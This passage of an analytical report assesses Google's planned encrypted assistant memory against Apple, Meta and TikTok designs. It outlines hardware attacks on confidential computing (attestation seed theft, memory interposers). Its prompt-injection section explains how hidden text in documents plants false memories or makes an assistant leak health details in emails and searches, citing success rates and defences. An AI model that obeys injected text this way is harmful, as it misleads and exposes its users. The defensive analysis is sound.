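For version 10, the processor applies H 245 times, and for version 11 it applies H 244 times. Anyone with the seed for version 11 can apply H once more to get the seed for version 10, but nobody can run H backwards. An attacker who breaks into a server with old firmware therefore can't sign a report that lists a newer version.

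The scheme fails if someone learns s. Shen and Qin extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the host's software and had to be able to replace its firmware, which an administrator can do remotely. They didn't need to open the server. An attacker who has s can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

AMD published a bulletin in May 2026 about the flaw that Shen and Qin used to get in. When they reported the theft of the seed, an AMD expert replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. But disclosure doesn't protect anyone who relies on Milan, because the original flaw is in code that AMD can't change once the chip has left the factory. The safest course is to reject attestation reports from Milan processors. In its 2025 brief, Google names SEV-SNP but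 not the generation of processor it uses.

An attacker who could forge a report could set up an unprotected server instead of breaking into a genuine enclave. The forged report would contain a digest from Google's ledger, and a phone that accepted it would send the data key to that server. In the 2025 system, the forgery would have to get past Borg Prime, not the phone. If phones start checking reports themselves, forged ones will become more valuable, because they would let someone cheat without leaving any trace in the ledger.

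### Tampering with the memory modules

The other main class of attack requires physical access to the server. Memory comes on modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. An attacker can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot to watch or redirect the data passing through.

The data is encrypted, but not as strongly as it could be. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel weakened the encryption for servers so that it could cover up to 1 TB. An interposer can exploit the same repeating patterns in SEV-SNP's encryption that a hypervisor can.

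These attacks have become cheap:

- **BadRAM**, from late 2024, broke AMD's protections with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. It made a memory module misreport its size, so that two addresses led to the same data. AMD's firmware now checks for this when the server starts, and the attestation report shows that the check took place.
- **Battering RAM**, from 2025, got past that check. Its interposer cost less than 50 euros, says KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped build it. It behaved normally at startup and began redirecting data later, which let the researchers corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. It works on AMD and Intel servers with DDR4 memory, an older standard, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. SecurityWeek found both chipmakers unconcerned because the attacker needs physical access.
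- **TEE.fail**, disclosed in October 2025, extended such attacks to DDR5, the newer standard. Earlier estimates had put the cost of watching a server's memory at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment.
- **DDRop**, a more recent attack that The Hacker News describes, uses an interposer costing under $200 and works against SEV-SNP and Intel's equivalents. It exploits the lack of a "freshness" guarantee, meaning that the processor can't be sure it has received the latest contents of its memory. This is the same weakness as a storage system returning version 412 of the user's database instead of 413, but inside the server.

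TEE.fail is the most relevant to Google's plans because it defeated current hardware. On Intel servers, the researchers stole the keys that sign attestation reports, then forged reports for programs that had no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they stole a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even though those processors can hide encrypted values from the hypervisor. Google's new TPU 8tx uses the same generation of AMD processors, according to TechRadar, but there is no evidence that Private AI Compute runs on that TPU.

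In the AMD attack, the researchers took one program's signing key, not AMD's attestation key, and they didn't read a user's documents. Stealing a data key or a transcript from Google's enclave would require a new attack designed for Google's program. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system. But installing the hardware and running the attack takes about three minutes, according to the account Schneier quotes.

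*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (Chuang et al., 2025) reports that AMD doesn't plan a fix because, AMD said, SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. The researchers expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future.

None of these attacks breaks into Google's TPUs, which also have to read the transcript. A TPU's main memory is in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for an interposer. But the lack of published attacks on TPUs is weak evidence that they are safe, because Google has kept most of them in its own data centres, whereas researchers can buy an AMD server and take it apart.

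### Would Google's guards stop this?

To use an interposer against Private AI Compute, an attacker would have to get into a Google data centre, open the right kind of server and control its host software. Google relies on several layers of physical security to prevent this, according to its 2025 brief. These seem to protect well against a burglar with $1,000 of equipment, and fairly well against a lone technician, who might reach the server but would need someone else's permissions to change its operating system.

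Google, however, makes the broader claim that its design protects against "any single or coordinated insider access". If the technician and an administrator worked together, they could do what SEV-SNP depends on the host not doing, and only Google's guards and internal procedures could stop them. Those may be excellent, but users can't check them.

Chuang and colleagues suggest letting users verify that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors in known, secure locations. These remedies suit networks where strangers can offer their own servers, but do little for a Pixel owner who already knows the server is in Google's data centre and wants protection from Google.

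Google's guards can't stop the company itself from physically tampering with its servers. It had no need to do so in 2025 because, as NCC Group pointed out, it could have had Borg Prime authorise a doctored program. If phones start comparing attestation reports with the public ledger, a doctored program will leave evidence, and tampering with servers will become one of the few ways to cheat secretly. Tampering is much harder to keep secret than a software change, since people have to open many servers and any of those people might talk. Better software checks would therefore still strengthen Google's promise, but they can't guarantee protection against Google itself.

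### Does it help that attackers can't pick their victim?

Google also says that the relay and the anonymous tokens keep an attacker from singling out one user. The timing flaw that NCC Group found weakens this protection. It still works reasonably well in a system that stores nothing, but is much less useful in one with a memory.

Suppose 1,000 servers share the work at random and an attacker can read everything on one of them. Each user makes 20 requests a day, or about 600 a month. The attacker would see about one request in every 1,000, so in a month a typical user would have one request exposed or none.

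Now suppose each request also brings the user's data key to the server, and the attacker can copy the encrypted databases. A single request is then enough to expose the user's whole memory. A user makes 600 requests in 30 days, and the chance that at least one of them reaches the attacker's server is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

The attacker still sees only 0.1% of the requests, but can open the memories of almost half the users. After a year, the attacker can open the memories of over 99.9% of users. The attacker doesn't have to pick out a politician in advance, because they can search the memories for the politician's name later.

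These numbers are invented, and they overstate the attacker's chances. For example, the interposer in TEE.fail could watch only one of a server's many memory channels. But the numbers do show how much the risk depends on how often the key leaves the phone. If the phone sent it once a day to one server, the chance of exposure in a month would fall to about 3%, although that server would then hold the key for longer.

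### What each kind of theft would expose

An attacker doesn't have to start with the enclave. The encrypted database and the user's devices are also worth stealing, and they yield very different things:

| What the attacker gets | Without a memory (2025) | With the planned memory |
|---|---|---|
| The encrypted database alone | There is no database | Its size, but none of the text |
| A locked device | Any data the thief can extract from it | The same, and possibly a key to the memory |
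| An unlocked device | Whatever is on the device | Potentially the whole memory, by asking the assistant |
| Access to a live enclave | Requests in progress | Requests in progress, and potentially the whole memory of each user who connects |
| A data key and a matching copy of the database | There is neither | Everything saved up to the date of the copy |

A thief could steal databases holding millions of people's conversations and be unable to read any of them, but could keep the copies in case a key became available. Guessing a 256-bit key will remain impractical, even with the quantum computers engineers hope to build. However, if the phone sends the data key to a new laptop using one of today's common public-key methods, a large quantum computer could one day recover the key from a recording of that exchange. Newer public-key methods can resist this, and a memory meant to last for decades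 should use them from the start.

Messaging apps limit the damage from a stolen key by constantly changing keys and deleting the old ones. A memory system can't fully use this method, because its current key must decrypt old transcripts. Changing the data key every month and re-encrypting the database with the new one would still help, because a thief would need a key and a copy of the database from the same month. But a matching pair would expose everything saved up to that point.

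A stolen phone affects one person, who will probably notice and can cut off the phone's access from another device. But the thief doesn't need an interposer or a flaw in AMD's processor. If the phone is unlocked, the thief may be able to find out from the assistant what the owner's doctor said, even if the conversation took place on another device. Losing a pair of glasses could be just as serious, although they store very little.

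Someone whose data leaked from a live enclave would probably never find out, because their phone would show an ordinary request and answer. That makes it important to limit what any one request can unlock. Google could give each month of the memory its own data key, which is simpler than having one for each subject. A question about yesterday's appointment would then usually bring only one month's key to the server, and an attacker watching that server would get only that month's memory.

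## What can go wrong even if the encryption holds?

Even if AMD's chip had no flaws and the data key never leaked, the assistant could still give the user the wrong date for stopping the tablets because of a sentence on a web page. Encryption limits who can read the memory, but it doesn't make the contents true or restrict what the assistant does with them after the enclave decrypts them.

### How a false memory gets in

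A language model receives the user's request and any attached documents as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts are instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by putting text in a document, web page or message that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The text can be too small or too pale to notice, so the user may see only an ordinary page about knee exercises.

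Hostile text can lead an assistant with a memory to save a false fact about the user, which may affect answers months later, whereas in a stateless system most of the harm ends with the request. The enclave would encrypt the false fact along with the true ones. Attestation wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the server would be running the program Google published.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on Gemini, in which an injected instruction can add a lasting entry to "Saved Info", the Gemini app's long-term memory. The entry might make Gemini recommend a particular crowdfunding project in every later conversation. The paper rates the safety impact of such disinformation as minor, and its financial and privacy impact as negligible. Those ratings may be fair for a chatbot that only talks, but an assistant that sends files or runs programs could do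 more damage.

### How often it works

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for both kinds of harm. The attacker could only alter a document that the user then gave to the assistant, couldn't see or edit the user's memory, and took no part in later conversations. To write the hostile text, the researchers had one AI model propose versions and another criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked with many documents and many false memories.

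The researchers built 700 test cases from 15 document sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 cases, the false memory concerned the user's beliefs or preferences, or how the assistant should talk. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as where to send files. They then tested 400 of the false memories in new conversations, without the original document, to see whether the assistant would retrieve and use them.

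The results for three of the models, when each model managed its own memory, were:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved a false memory about beliefs or behaviour | 88.6% | 99.8% | 64.2% |
| Saved a false memory about actions | 67.0% | 91.5% | 6.5% |
| Acted on a false memory during a related task, once it was retrieved | 89% | 79% | 60% |

When a separate program decided what to save, Gemini's first two figures fell to 54.2% and 59.0%.

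Across the six models, the memory system retrieved the false memories for 90–98% of related requests but only 3–18% of unrelated ones. This makes them hard to notice, since a false memory about tablets would seldom surface until the user asked about tablets. On related requests, the whole attack, from document to changed behaviour, succeeded 41–74% of the time for beliefs and behaviour. For actions, it succeeded 3–66% of the time, depending on the model.

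These rates apply only when the user has already given the assistant the hostile document, so they aren't the chance that an ordinary user falls victim. The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on public chatbot websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, but the researchers don't report testing Gemini this way.

*ER-MIA* (2026) reports that planted memories degrade a model's reasoning even when the correct memories are still there, so the doctor's real instruction in Monday's transcript might not be enough to protect the user. Searching the memory for suspicious wording may not help much either. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory software often summarises or rewrites what it saves, so the hostile meaning can survive after the suspicious wording is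 gone.

### Can Google stop it?

The simplest defence Pulipaka and colleagues tested was a set of standing instructions not to form memories from injected text in outside documents. It cut Gemini's rate from 88.6% to zero, and the rate stayed at zero when the attacker adapted the hostile text to the defence. The same instructions hardly helped GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8% of the false memories about beliefs and behaviour. A more elaborate set of instructions held the rate for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, to 6.2%, but an adapted attack raised it to 64.6%. Google would be unwise to assume that a defence that works for one version of Gemini will work for the next.

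This defence also seems to conflict with what Google wants the memory to do. In the smart-glasses scenario, the assistant has to save an instruction sheet, which is text from outside. The researchers checked that their defences still let a model save something when the user directly asked, but an assistant that follows a user around all day will have to save much of its context without being asked.

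A better rule for Google would be to save outside text with a label recording its source, and never to turn it into a fact about the user. Saving "A web page opened on 3 March recommends 20 mg" is much safer than saving "The user takes 20 mg". The model could still be fooled when it read the text again, so Google would also need a rule that text with this label can't authorise an action.

Google could also scan documents for hostile passages before the main model reads them. The study's best scanner, which used a small open model, was good at locating these passages. Private AI Compute already sends answers through safety modules inside enclaves, so a scanner for incoming text would fit the architecture.

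Encryption makes it harder to clean up after an attack. If a new attack spread through the Gemini app, Google could search users' saved information for signs of it. With the encrypted memory, Google would have to send out a cleanup program and wait for each user's device to unlock the database.

Google's 2025 technical brief covers insiders, software bugs and attackers who exploit flaws in the system, but it doesn't discuss prompt injection. Pogorelec mentions no defence against it in the September 2026 announcement. Google may still have one, but it should be tested separately, because an audit of the encryption would not show whether a hostile web page can manipulate the model.

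### When data leaves the enclave

Hostile text can also make an assistant disclose a true memory, if the assistant can send it to someone. An assistant that could only show answers on the user's own screen would be fairly safe, but users will want it to send emails and book appointments, which both pass information to someone else.

A user might ask the assistant to move a physiotherapy appointment. The clinic needs only a name and a new time, but the assistant also has access to a conversation about the user's biopsy and might give the biopsy as the reason. Encryption would protect the message in transit, but the clinic would then decrypt and read it, and neither Google's enclave nor the user's keys could be used to undo the disclosure.

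A web search could leak data in the same way. If the assistant searched for the name of the tablets together with the user's diagnosis, the search company would receive both. If that company was Google, it would receive through the search the same information it had promised not to see inside the enclave.

In its 2025 brief, Google says no user data leaves the protected environment without "explicit user intent or action". The rule is sensible, but prompt injection makes it hard to apply. A user who says "reply to this email" intends to send a reply, but hidden text in the email could make the assistant include advice from the user's doctor, which the user never approved sharing.

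The assistant could show the user each email's recipient and full text before sending it. This works for an occasional email, but someone who has to approve forty messages a day will soon stop reading them. Google could also split the work between two models. The first would read incoming email without access to the memory and pass on only a few fixed items, such as a date and a time. The second could then consult the memory without seeing the email itself. This would prevent many attacks, but the assistant would be less useful for tasks that need more than those fixed items.

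Google already warns users of the Gemini app about similar risks. In its privacy information, Google (2026) says the creator of a Canvas app, a small program made with Gemini, can see any data a user shares with the app and save that data elsewhere. Anyone with the public link can also view and edit the data saved with the app. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* (2026) reports that Google has issued new cautions about connecting Gmail and Drive to Gemini. Caution makes sense because anyone who knows a user's address can send an email for the assistant to read.

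### Seeing and correcting the memory

A user who can see a false memory can remove it. Under "Personal context" in the Gemini app's settings, users can find, edit or delete the information they have asked Gemini to remember, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. They can also delete past chats, choose when old activity expires and decide whether Google may use their data to improve its AI.

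In November 2026 Google added Memory summary, a page that shows, by category, what the app has learned from a user's chats. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, welcomes having everything in one window. Google officially limits the feature to adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the United States.

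These controls are for the ordinary Gemini app. Google promises in a diagram caption that data in the encrypted memory will stay "fully private and under your control", but Pogorelec doesn't describe how users will view, correct or delete it, or whether old memories will expire.

Google could build a similar page for the encrypted memory. The enclave would write the summary and send it to the user's device, so Google wouldn't see it. But a summary of years of transcripts has to leave things out, possibly including a false memory the user would want to correct. And if the user deleted "takes blood-pressure tablets" from the summary but the transcript stayed in the database, the next summary could include the line again. Users need to be able to open the source of each memory and delete that too, along with any search index built from it.

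### Deleting by destroying keys

A company that deletes a file usually has to find every copy, including those in old backups. But if the user's devices destroy every copy of the data key, all copies of the encrypted memory become unreadable at once, even ones Google has lost track of. The US standards agency NIST accepts key destruction as a way to erase encrypted storage, as long as the encryption is strong and no copy of the key survives.

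Destroying the key is a good way to delete everything. Deleting one conversation takes more work, because the same key may open the rest of the memory. To delete the talk with the doctor, the assistant would have to remove the transcript and anything derived from it, then change the data key, as after the loss of a device, and destroy every copy of the old key. Otherwise an old backup would still contain the transcript, and the current key would still open it. Separate keys for each recording or month would make this easier. With monthly keys, the devices could make memories expire after a year just by destroying the oldest key each month.

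The hard part is knowing that every copy of the key is gone. A tablet that has been unused for six months may still have one. A backup of Google's database may contain the wrapped data key, so the devices also need to replace their wrapping keys. A recovery vault and any enclave using the memory at the time must erase their copies too.

Destroying keys does not affect information that has already left the memory. The clinic would still have its email, and the user's photo library might still have a screenshot of the answer.

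### What a court could demand

No product is publicly known to use this memory yet, so no court can have ruled on legal access to it, but existing law gives some idea of the likely disputes.

A court can order a company to hand over data it holds. Under the 2025 design, Google's servers had no transcript to hand over once a request ended. With the memory, Google would have an encrypted database it couldn't read, and probably records of when someone used it. *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference* goes as far as to say users' queries in such systems can't be "compelled by a subpoena".

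Encryption may largely prevent Google from giving investigators readable text from the memory, but they could get the user's information in other ways. They may not need the memory if the original emails are still in an ordinary Gmail account, which Google can read. They could also ask the people the assistant wrote to. In the United States, investigators can have a provider preserve existing records while they seek a court order, so they could have Google keep a copy of the encrypted database. If they later seized the phone and extracted the key, they could read that copy even if the user had since deleted part of the memory.

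A court might also order Google to change its software so that the enclave copied a suspect's key. In the nearest well-known precedent, in 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government withdrew after getting into the phone another way, so the case didn't settle whether a court can require this. If users' devices check a public ledger, Google couldn't obey a similar order without leaving evidence, but the ledger wouldn't stop a court from making one.

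Someone who seizes an unlocked phone doesn't need to break the encryption. A police officer might only have to ask the assistant, "Where was I on the 14th?", and the answer could draw on recordings made by the user's glasses or laptop. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in Riley v. California generally requires police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone. The government conceded in that case that its power to search people on arrest didn't extend to files stored remotely. Whether a warrant for a phone would also let police question the assistant about memory stored on Google's servers probably depends on the warrant's wording.

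US courts have disagreed about when the police can force someone to unlock a device, and in Britain refusing a valid order to disclose a key is a crime. Requiring a separate PIN to open the memory would help against a thief or a curious partner, but less against a court that can punish the user for refusing to provide it. Using another device to cut off a seized phone's access to the memory could count as destroying evidence.

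### People who never agreed to be remembered

The transcript also includes the doctor's words. Some US states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. A patient can ask a doctor for permission, but someone wearing smart glasses on a busy street can't ask everyone who walks past.

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, exempts people who use personal data for purely personal or household purposes, which would normally include filming a birthday party at home. But in 2014 the EU's highest court ruled, under an earlier law with the same exemption, that the exemption didn't cover a homeowner whose security camera also recorded a public footpath. Someone who records strangers all day and keeps the results in a searchable memory seems closer to that homeowner's case. How a court would treat an encrypted memory is untested.

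The exemption doesn't protect companies that supply the means of processing, so Google could have legal duties even when the wearer has none. This may be true even if Google can't read the data, since the same court has held that an organisation can share responsibility for personal data without having access to it. Google would write the software that determines what to save, which is a reason to hold it at least partly responsible.

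Bystanders would still find it hard to use their rights. A woman who thought a stranger's glasses had recorded her could ask Google to delete the recording, but Google wouldn't know which database held it and couldn't search the databases to find out. The GDPR excuses a company from some requests when it can show that it can't identify the person concerned. She would have to ask the wearer, whose name she probably doesn't know. Google's plan to redact faces before Gemini processes a scene would help if it also applied to what the memory saves, but a voice or a name in conversation can also identify someone.

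Portnoy and Klosowski point out that encryption can't guarantee what happens to a message after it reaches the recipient's phone. People accept this because they trust the friend they are writing to. But if the friend's assistant saves a message set to disappear after a day, the message could remain in its memory for years without either friend realising. Google could prevent this by letting messaging apps exclude such messages from the assistant's memory.

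## How does the design compare with those of Apple, Meta and TikTok?

Like Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok have each designed a cloud system for AI that should keep the company from reading users' data. All four designs combine protected hardware, attestation and requests that don't name the user. They differ most in what stays on the server after a request and in how much outsiders can inspect.

### Apple keeps nothing

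Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, more than a year before Google's system. Apple devices use it for AI requests that are too complex for their own models. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the document that introduced the system, sets five requirements:

- **Stateless computation:** a server may use personal data only to fulfil the user's request, and must keep none of it afterwards, even in a log.
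- **Enforceable guarantees:** technology must enforce the privacy promises, so that they don't depend on equipment Apple can't fully analyse.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's staff must have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker must not be able to go after one user's data without attacking the whole system.
- **Verifiable transparency:** researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it.

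Apple's rule on stateless computation excludes a memory like Google's. To enforce it, Apple's software deletes a request's data after sending the response. Each server also encrypts its data disk with a random key, which it never saves and replaces at every restart. If a bug wrote the doctor's transcript to the disk, nobody could read it after the next restart. Google's memory couldn't use such a key because it needs one that lasts.

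Like Google, Apple uses anonymous credentials and another company's relay to stop attackers from targeting a chosen person. The iPhone also encrypts each request so that only a small group of servers can open it. If the group were 10 servers out of 1,000, an attacker who controlled one server and could divert every request to it could still open only about 1% of them. The equipment that picks the group can't identify the user, so it can't steer a politician's requests to the attacker's server. This step would protect users much less in a system with a memory, where a single request containing the key could expose years of conversations.

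### What a stateless rule gains and gives up

Apple's design has no stored conversations that could be lost and no lasting keys that would need to be recovered if a user's phone broke. It also doesn't need a permanent identifier to link requests made on different days.

A stateless rule is also easier to check, because any code that saves a user's transcript violates it. Google's software will save transcripts by design, so a researcher has to confirm that it encrypts each one with the right key, sends it to the right database and then erases the key.

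The drawback, as with Google's 2025 system, is that the device has to supply all the context each time and the server repeats a lot of work. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a system with a similar rule. WhatsApp sends the whole conversation again with every request, and Meta has turned off the store of intermediate results that would let its model avoid reprocessing earlier messages.

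Suppose a conversation has 20 exchanges of 200 words each. The complete text is 4,000 words, but the server handles 200 words for the first exchange, 400 for the second and 4,000 for the last:

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000 words

That is more than ten times the length of the conversation. Text chat users may never notice, because the company pays for the extra computing. The repetition would be much more expensive with long recordings. A server with a memory could also save the model's intermediate results, but it would then have to protect those too.

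### Apple's system on Google's computers

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and running AI agents that use other software. Some requests from Apple's users therefore go to Google's data centres, but Apple's system handles them there, not Private AI Compute. Apple also drew on the technologies behind Gemini to build its latest models.

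The new servers combine Intel processors with TDX (Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP), NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs, the most common chips for large AI models), and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says the GPUs are from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Neither company's account of the system mentions TPUs.

Apple says its five requirements "remain exactly the same" on Google's servers, so the system still keeps no user data. It also says it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop attacks from outside the protected virtual machine. This is sensible because many attacks on such machines start with control of the host's software.

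Apple also applies its rules on inspection and staff access to the host's software, which adds a second barrier beyond the processor's own protection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that the two companies built an open-source version of the host software, which outsiders can examine. Apple also keeps the attestation keys in a separate protected machine that receives no outside input. An attacker who broke into the program that reads requests would still have to break into that machine to reach the keys.

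Apple also adds an append-only list, protected by public-key cryptography, of every Google Cloud machine in the system. For any component that an attacker could use to extract user data, Apple also requires hardware from at least two independent manufacturers to attest to the software.

These measures look useful against forged attestation reports like those in the TEE.fail attack, because an attacker should also need a second manufacturer's approval and a machine on the list. But the list wouldn't stop a technician from tampering with a listed machine inside Google's building.

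Apple's design also has the advantage of splitting control between two companies, whereas Google controls both the software and the data center for Private AI Compute. Google owns the machines Apple uses, but Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Google could still tamper with the hardware, and Apple could still approve a bad program.

Not all of the protections were ready at the announcement. Apple said the Google Cloud version would move gradually towards the full set during a preview over the summer.

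### Meta's two systems

Meta calls its protected cloud system Private Processing. The WhatsApp version keeps no messages after a session ends. The planned version for AI glasses will store messages, or at least enough context to recall earlier conversations and moments.

In the WhatsApp system, the phone checks the server more directly than a Pixel phone did in Google's 2025 design. WhatsApp contains AMD's root key, which is at the top of the certificate chain for AMD's processors, and uses it to check that a genuine AMD chip signed the attestation report. The app also checks that the report is fresh and that Cloudflare has recorded the server's programs in a public log.

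Meta openly acknowledges some weaknesses in its hardware. Its system uses NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which don't encrypt their main memory or the data that travels between them when several share the work. Meta thinks the speed of these connections and the way NVIDIA packages the chip make spying difficult, and it is considering newer GPUs that can encrypt the traffic between chips. Apple chose Blackwell GPUs, which have that ability.

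Meta described the version for glasses on 23 September 2026, the same day that Google announced its memory. Meta wants the glasses to offload heavy tasks such as live transcription, searches of personal context and long-term recall.

Meta set five requirements of its own. Data must stay protected from Meta and the software that runs the servers, both in storage and in use. Any attempt to weaken the protections must either stop the system or become publicly detectable. The public ledger must list every version of the protected virtual machines that Meta uses. An attacker must not be able to target one user's session or stored data without attacking the whole system. Only a key that the user provides may unlock stored data.

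A conversation with the doctor would go through roughly these steps:

1. The glasses check the server's hardware and software against the ledger, and refuse to connect if the check fails.
2. They send the recording through another company's relay to a TEE, which processes it.
3. The TEE encrypts whatever it will keep with the user's key, and Meta stores the result.
4. When the user asks about the tablets on another day, the device gives the key to a TEE that has passed the same kind of check.
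5. That TEE decrypts the stored conversation and finds the answer.

Meta's design is very close to Google's. Both companies store data they shouldn't be able to read, and the user's device lets a checked enclave temporarily decrypt it. Meta's system has the same weakness as Google's, since an attacker inside the enclave during step 5 could copy the key along with the conversation.

Meta also tries to hide which records a search reads by putting the storage and search software inside the TEE. Pogorelec reports that this limits what an outside database can observe and makes searches faster. It probably doesn't hide everything, because the TEE still has to fetch encrypted data that Meta stores.

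The glasses also fetch their anonymous tokens on randomised schedules. This would help with the timing problem that NCC Group found in Google's system, where a phone contacted the token server for each new prompt. If the glasses collected a token at 4 a.m. and used it at noon, the collection time would reveal little about who sent the noon request. Google could do the same, though it would still have to prevent the stored database from linking a user's sessions.

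Meta also has a better use for server-side memory than the uses Google has described. Meta could store months of recordings from a pair of glasses, which are too large to send again with each question.

On 25 September, however, Meta was still "readying" the private option for glasses, according to *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026). It was also preparing one for Muse, its AI assistant, which gives each user a virtual machine. Meta could train its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opted out. Fried adds that some of Muse's privacy changes don't apply when people use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app. A strong design for one product therefore doesn't show how Meta treats data in another.

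Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Fried that confidential processing "doesn't solve the problem" of putting surveillance devices in the world. He is right about bystanders, since the encryption gives them no say over a recording.

### TikTok's open-source design

Two TikTok employees presented the company's system, Private Verifiable Compute, on 2 June 2026 at PEPR, a USENIX conference on privacy engineering. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) describes a service that would process sensitive prompts and context without letting the service provider see them.

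The design has three parts. Private processing uses TEEs to protect data while a model works on it. Private storage protects data between requests with an encryption key that the user controls. Open code and remote attestation should let outsiders check both. TikTok also wants to separate the user's identity from each request.

TikTok's design, like Google's memory, centers on a key that the user controls, but TikTok's slides don't explain how that control would work. The key could stay on one phone, move between several devices or sit in a recovery service, and these choices would give very different protection. Sun and Guzzo give a private AI chatbot as an example, but they don't name any product that uses the system or the maker of the protected hardware.

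TikTok is open about its commercial motive. It thinks the technology could allow AI features that privacy concerns and legal duties would otherwise hold back. That gives the company a reason to build the system well, but better privacy technology may also lead companies to collect data they would previously have left alone. The same applies to Google's memory, which would bring years of personal context to a server that used to delete everything.

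### The designs side by side

The table treats Meta's two versions separately because only the one for glasses stores user data.

| System | Hardware | Does user data persist? | Who holds the keys to stored data? | What can outsiders inspect? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's memory for Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google TPUs in the 2025 system | Yes, encrypted | The user's devices | Digests and audits; access to the programs themselves is unclear | Planned; the stateless version is in use |
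| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips; on Google Cloud, Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan | No | Nobody, since Apple stores no user data | Every production program, research tools and some source code | In use; Google Cloud version in preview from summer 2026 |
| Meta Private Processing for WhatsApp | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | No | Nobody, since Meta stores no user data | Programs, for eligible researchers; a log run by Cloudflare; audits | In use |
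| Meta Private Processing for glasses | Protected virtual machines using CPUs and GPUs | Yes, encrypted | The user | A public ledger of virtual machine versions | In preparation in September 2026 |
| TikTok Private Verifiable Compute | TEEs from an unnamed maker | Yes, encrypted | The user | Source code | Open-source project with no named product |

### Who lets outsiders see the most?

Apple, which already has a system in use, committed in 2024 to publish every program that its production servers run, not just their digests. The user's phone sends data only to a server whose software matches an entry in a public log. Researchers can also run a slightly modified copy of the system on a Mac, and Apple pays for important findings. For the version on Google Cloud, Apple plans to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode.

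Apple's design still has gaps. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers have to work out what the rest does from compiled programs. It also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a program after logging it. If Apple logged a bad version on 1 March, researchers might not see the program until 30 May. They could then use the log to prove that Apple had approved it, but that would be too late to protect anyone whose data had leaked in April.

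Meta gives less access. It releases its programs to "eligible researchers" and keeps its AI models and their standing instructions private. Cloudflare's log still contains digests of these private items, so an outsider can tell that Meta has changed the instructions but can't read the new ones. The log is a simple list, without the hash tree that lets anyone prove that the operator hasn't removed an entry. Users have to trust Cloudflare to keep the list honestly, although that is better than trusting Meta.

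Meta's audits are more informative than Google's 2025 audit about whether the problems found were fixed. Trail of Bits reports that Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems it found before launch and partly fixed four. Meta deliberately left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and the audit report gives Meta's reason for each. Google's 2025 audit shows only that NCC Group had reported the eleven problems. NCC Group (2025) also reviewed Meta's WhatsApp summaries.

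TikTok open-sourced the code of Private Verifiable Compute in December 2025, and reading it is easier than reverse-engineering Apple's compiled programs. But users can't tell from the code alone what TikTok would run on its servers. For that, they would need a working service whose attestation matched the published code.

Academic researchers have gone further towards showing that openness is practical. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system for private AI that runs on Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which companies can buy. The system includes attestation for both chips and a log that outsiders can verify. This prototype weakens any argument that private AI requires secret hardware, but it doesn't show that a company could run such a system for hundreds of millions of people.

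Google uses a hash tree for its record, which is an advantage over Cloudflare's simple list. But evidence from 2025 suggests that Google was behind both Apple and Meta in letting users' devices and outside researchers check the servers. Its September 2026 release may have narrowed the gap. Google could close much of the remaining gap by publishing the programs from which its digests are computed, as Apple does.

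### Was Google's memory a new idea?

Google's design is only partly new. In January 2026, *MemTrust* proposed protecting a cloud memory for AI with trusted execution environments (TEEs). The paper started from the same conflict that Google describes: a central memory is more useful because several assistants can share it, but its owner has to trust the cloud company. TikTok presented private storage with a user-controlled key in June, more than three months before Google's announcement. Meta announced a nearly identical arrangement on the same day as Google.

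Google's and Meta's designs are probably similar because there are few ways to solve the problem. If a model on a server has to read stored data that the company mustn't see, the obvious solution is to let the user's device unlock the data inside a checked enclave. Neither company is likely to have copied the other's announcement, since systems like these take far longer than a day to design.

Google has a good chance of putting secure server-side memory into wide use. Pixel owners already use Private AI Compute, where Google can run its Gemini models on its own chips. TikTok has named no product, and Meta's working system for WhatsApp has no stored memory.

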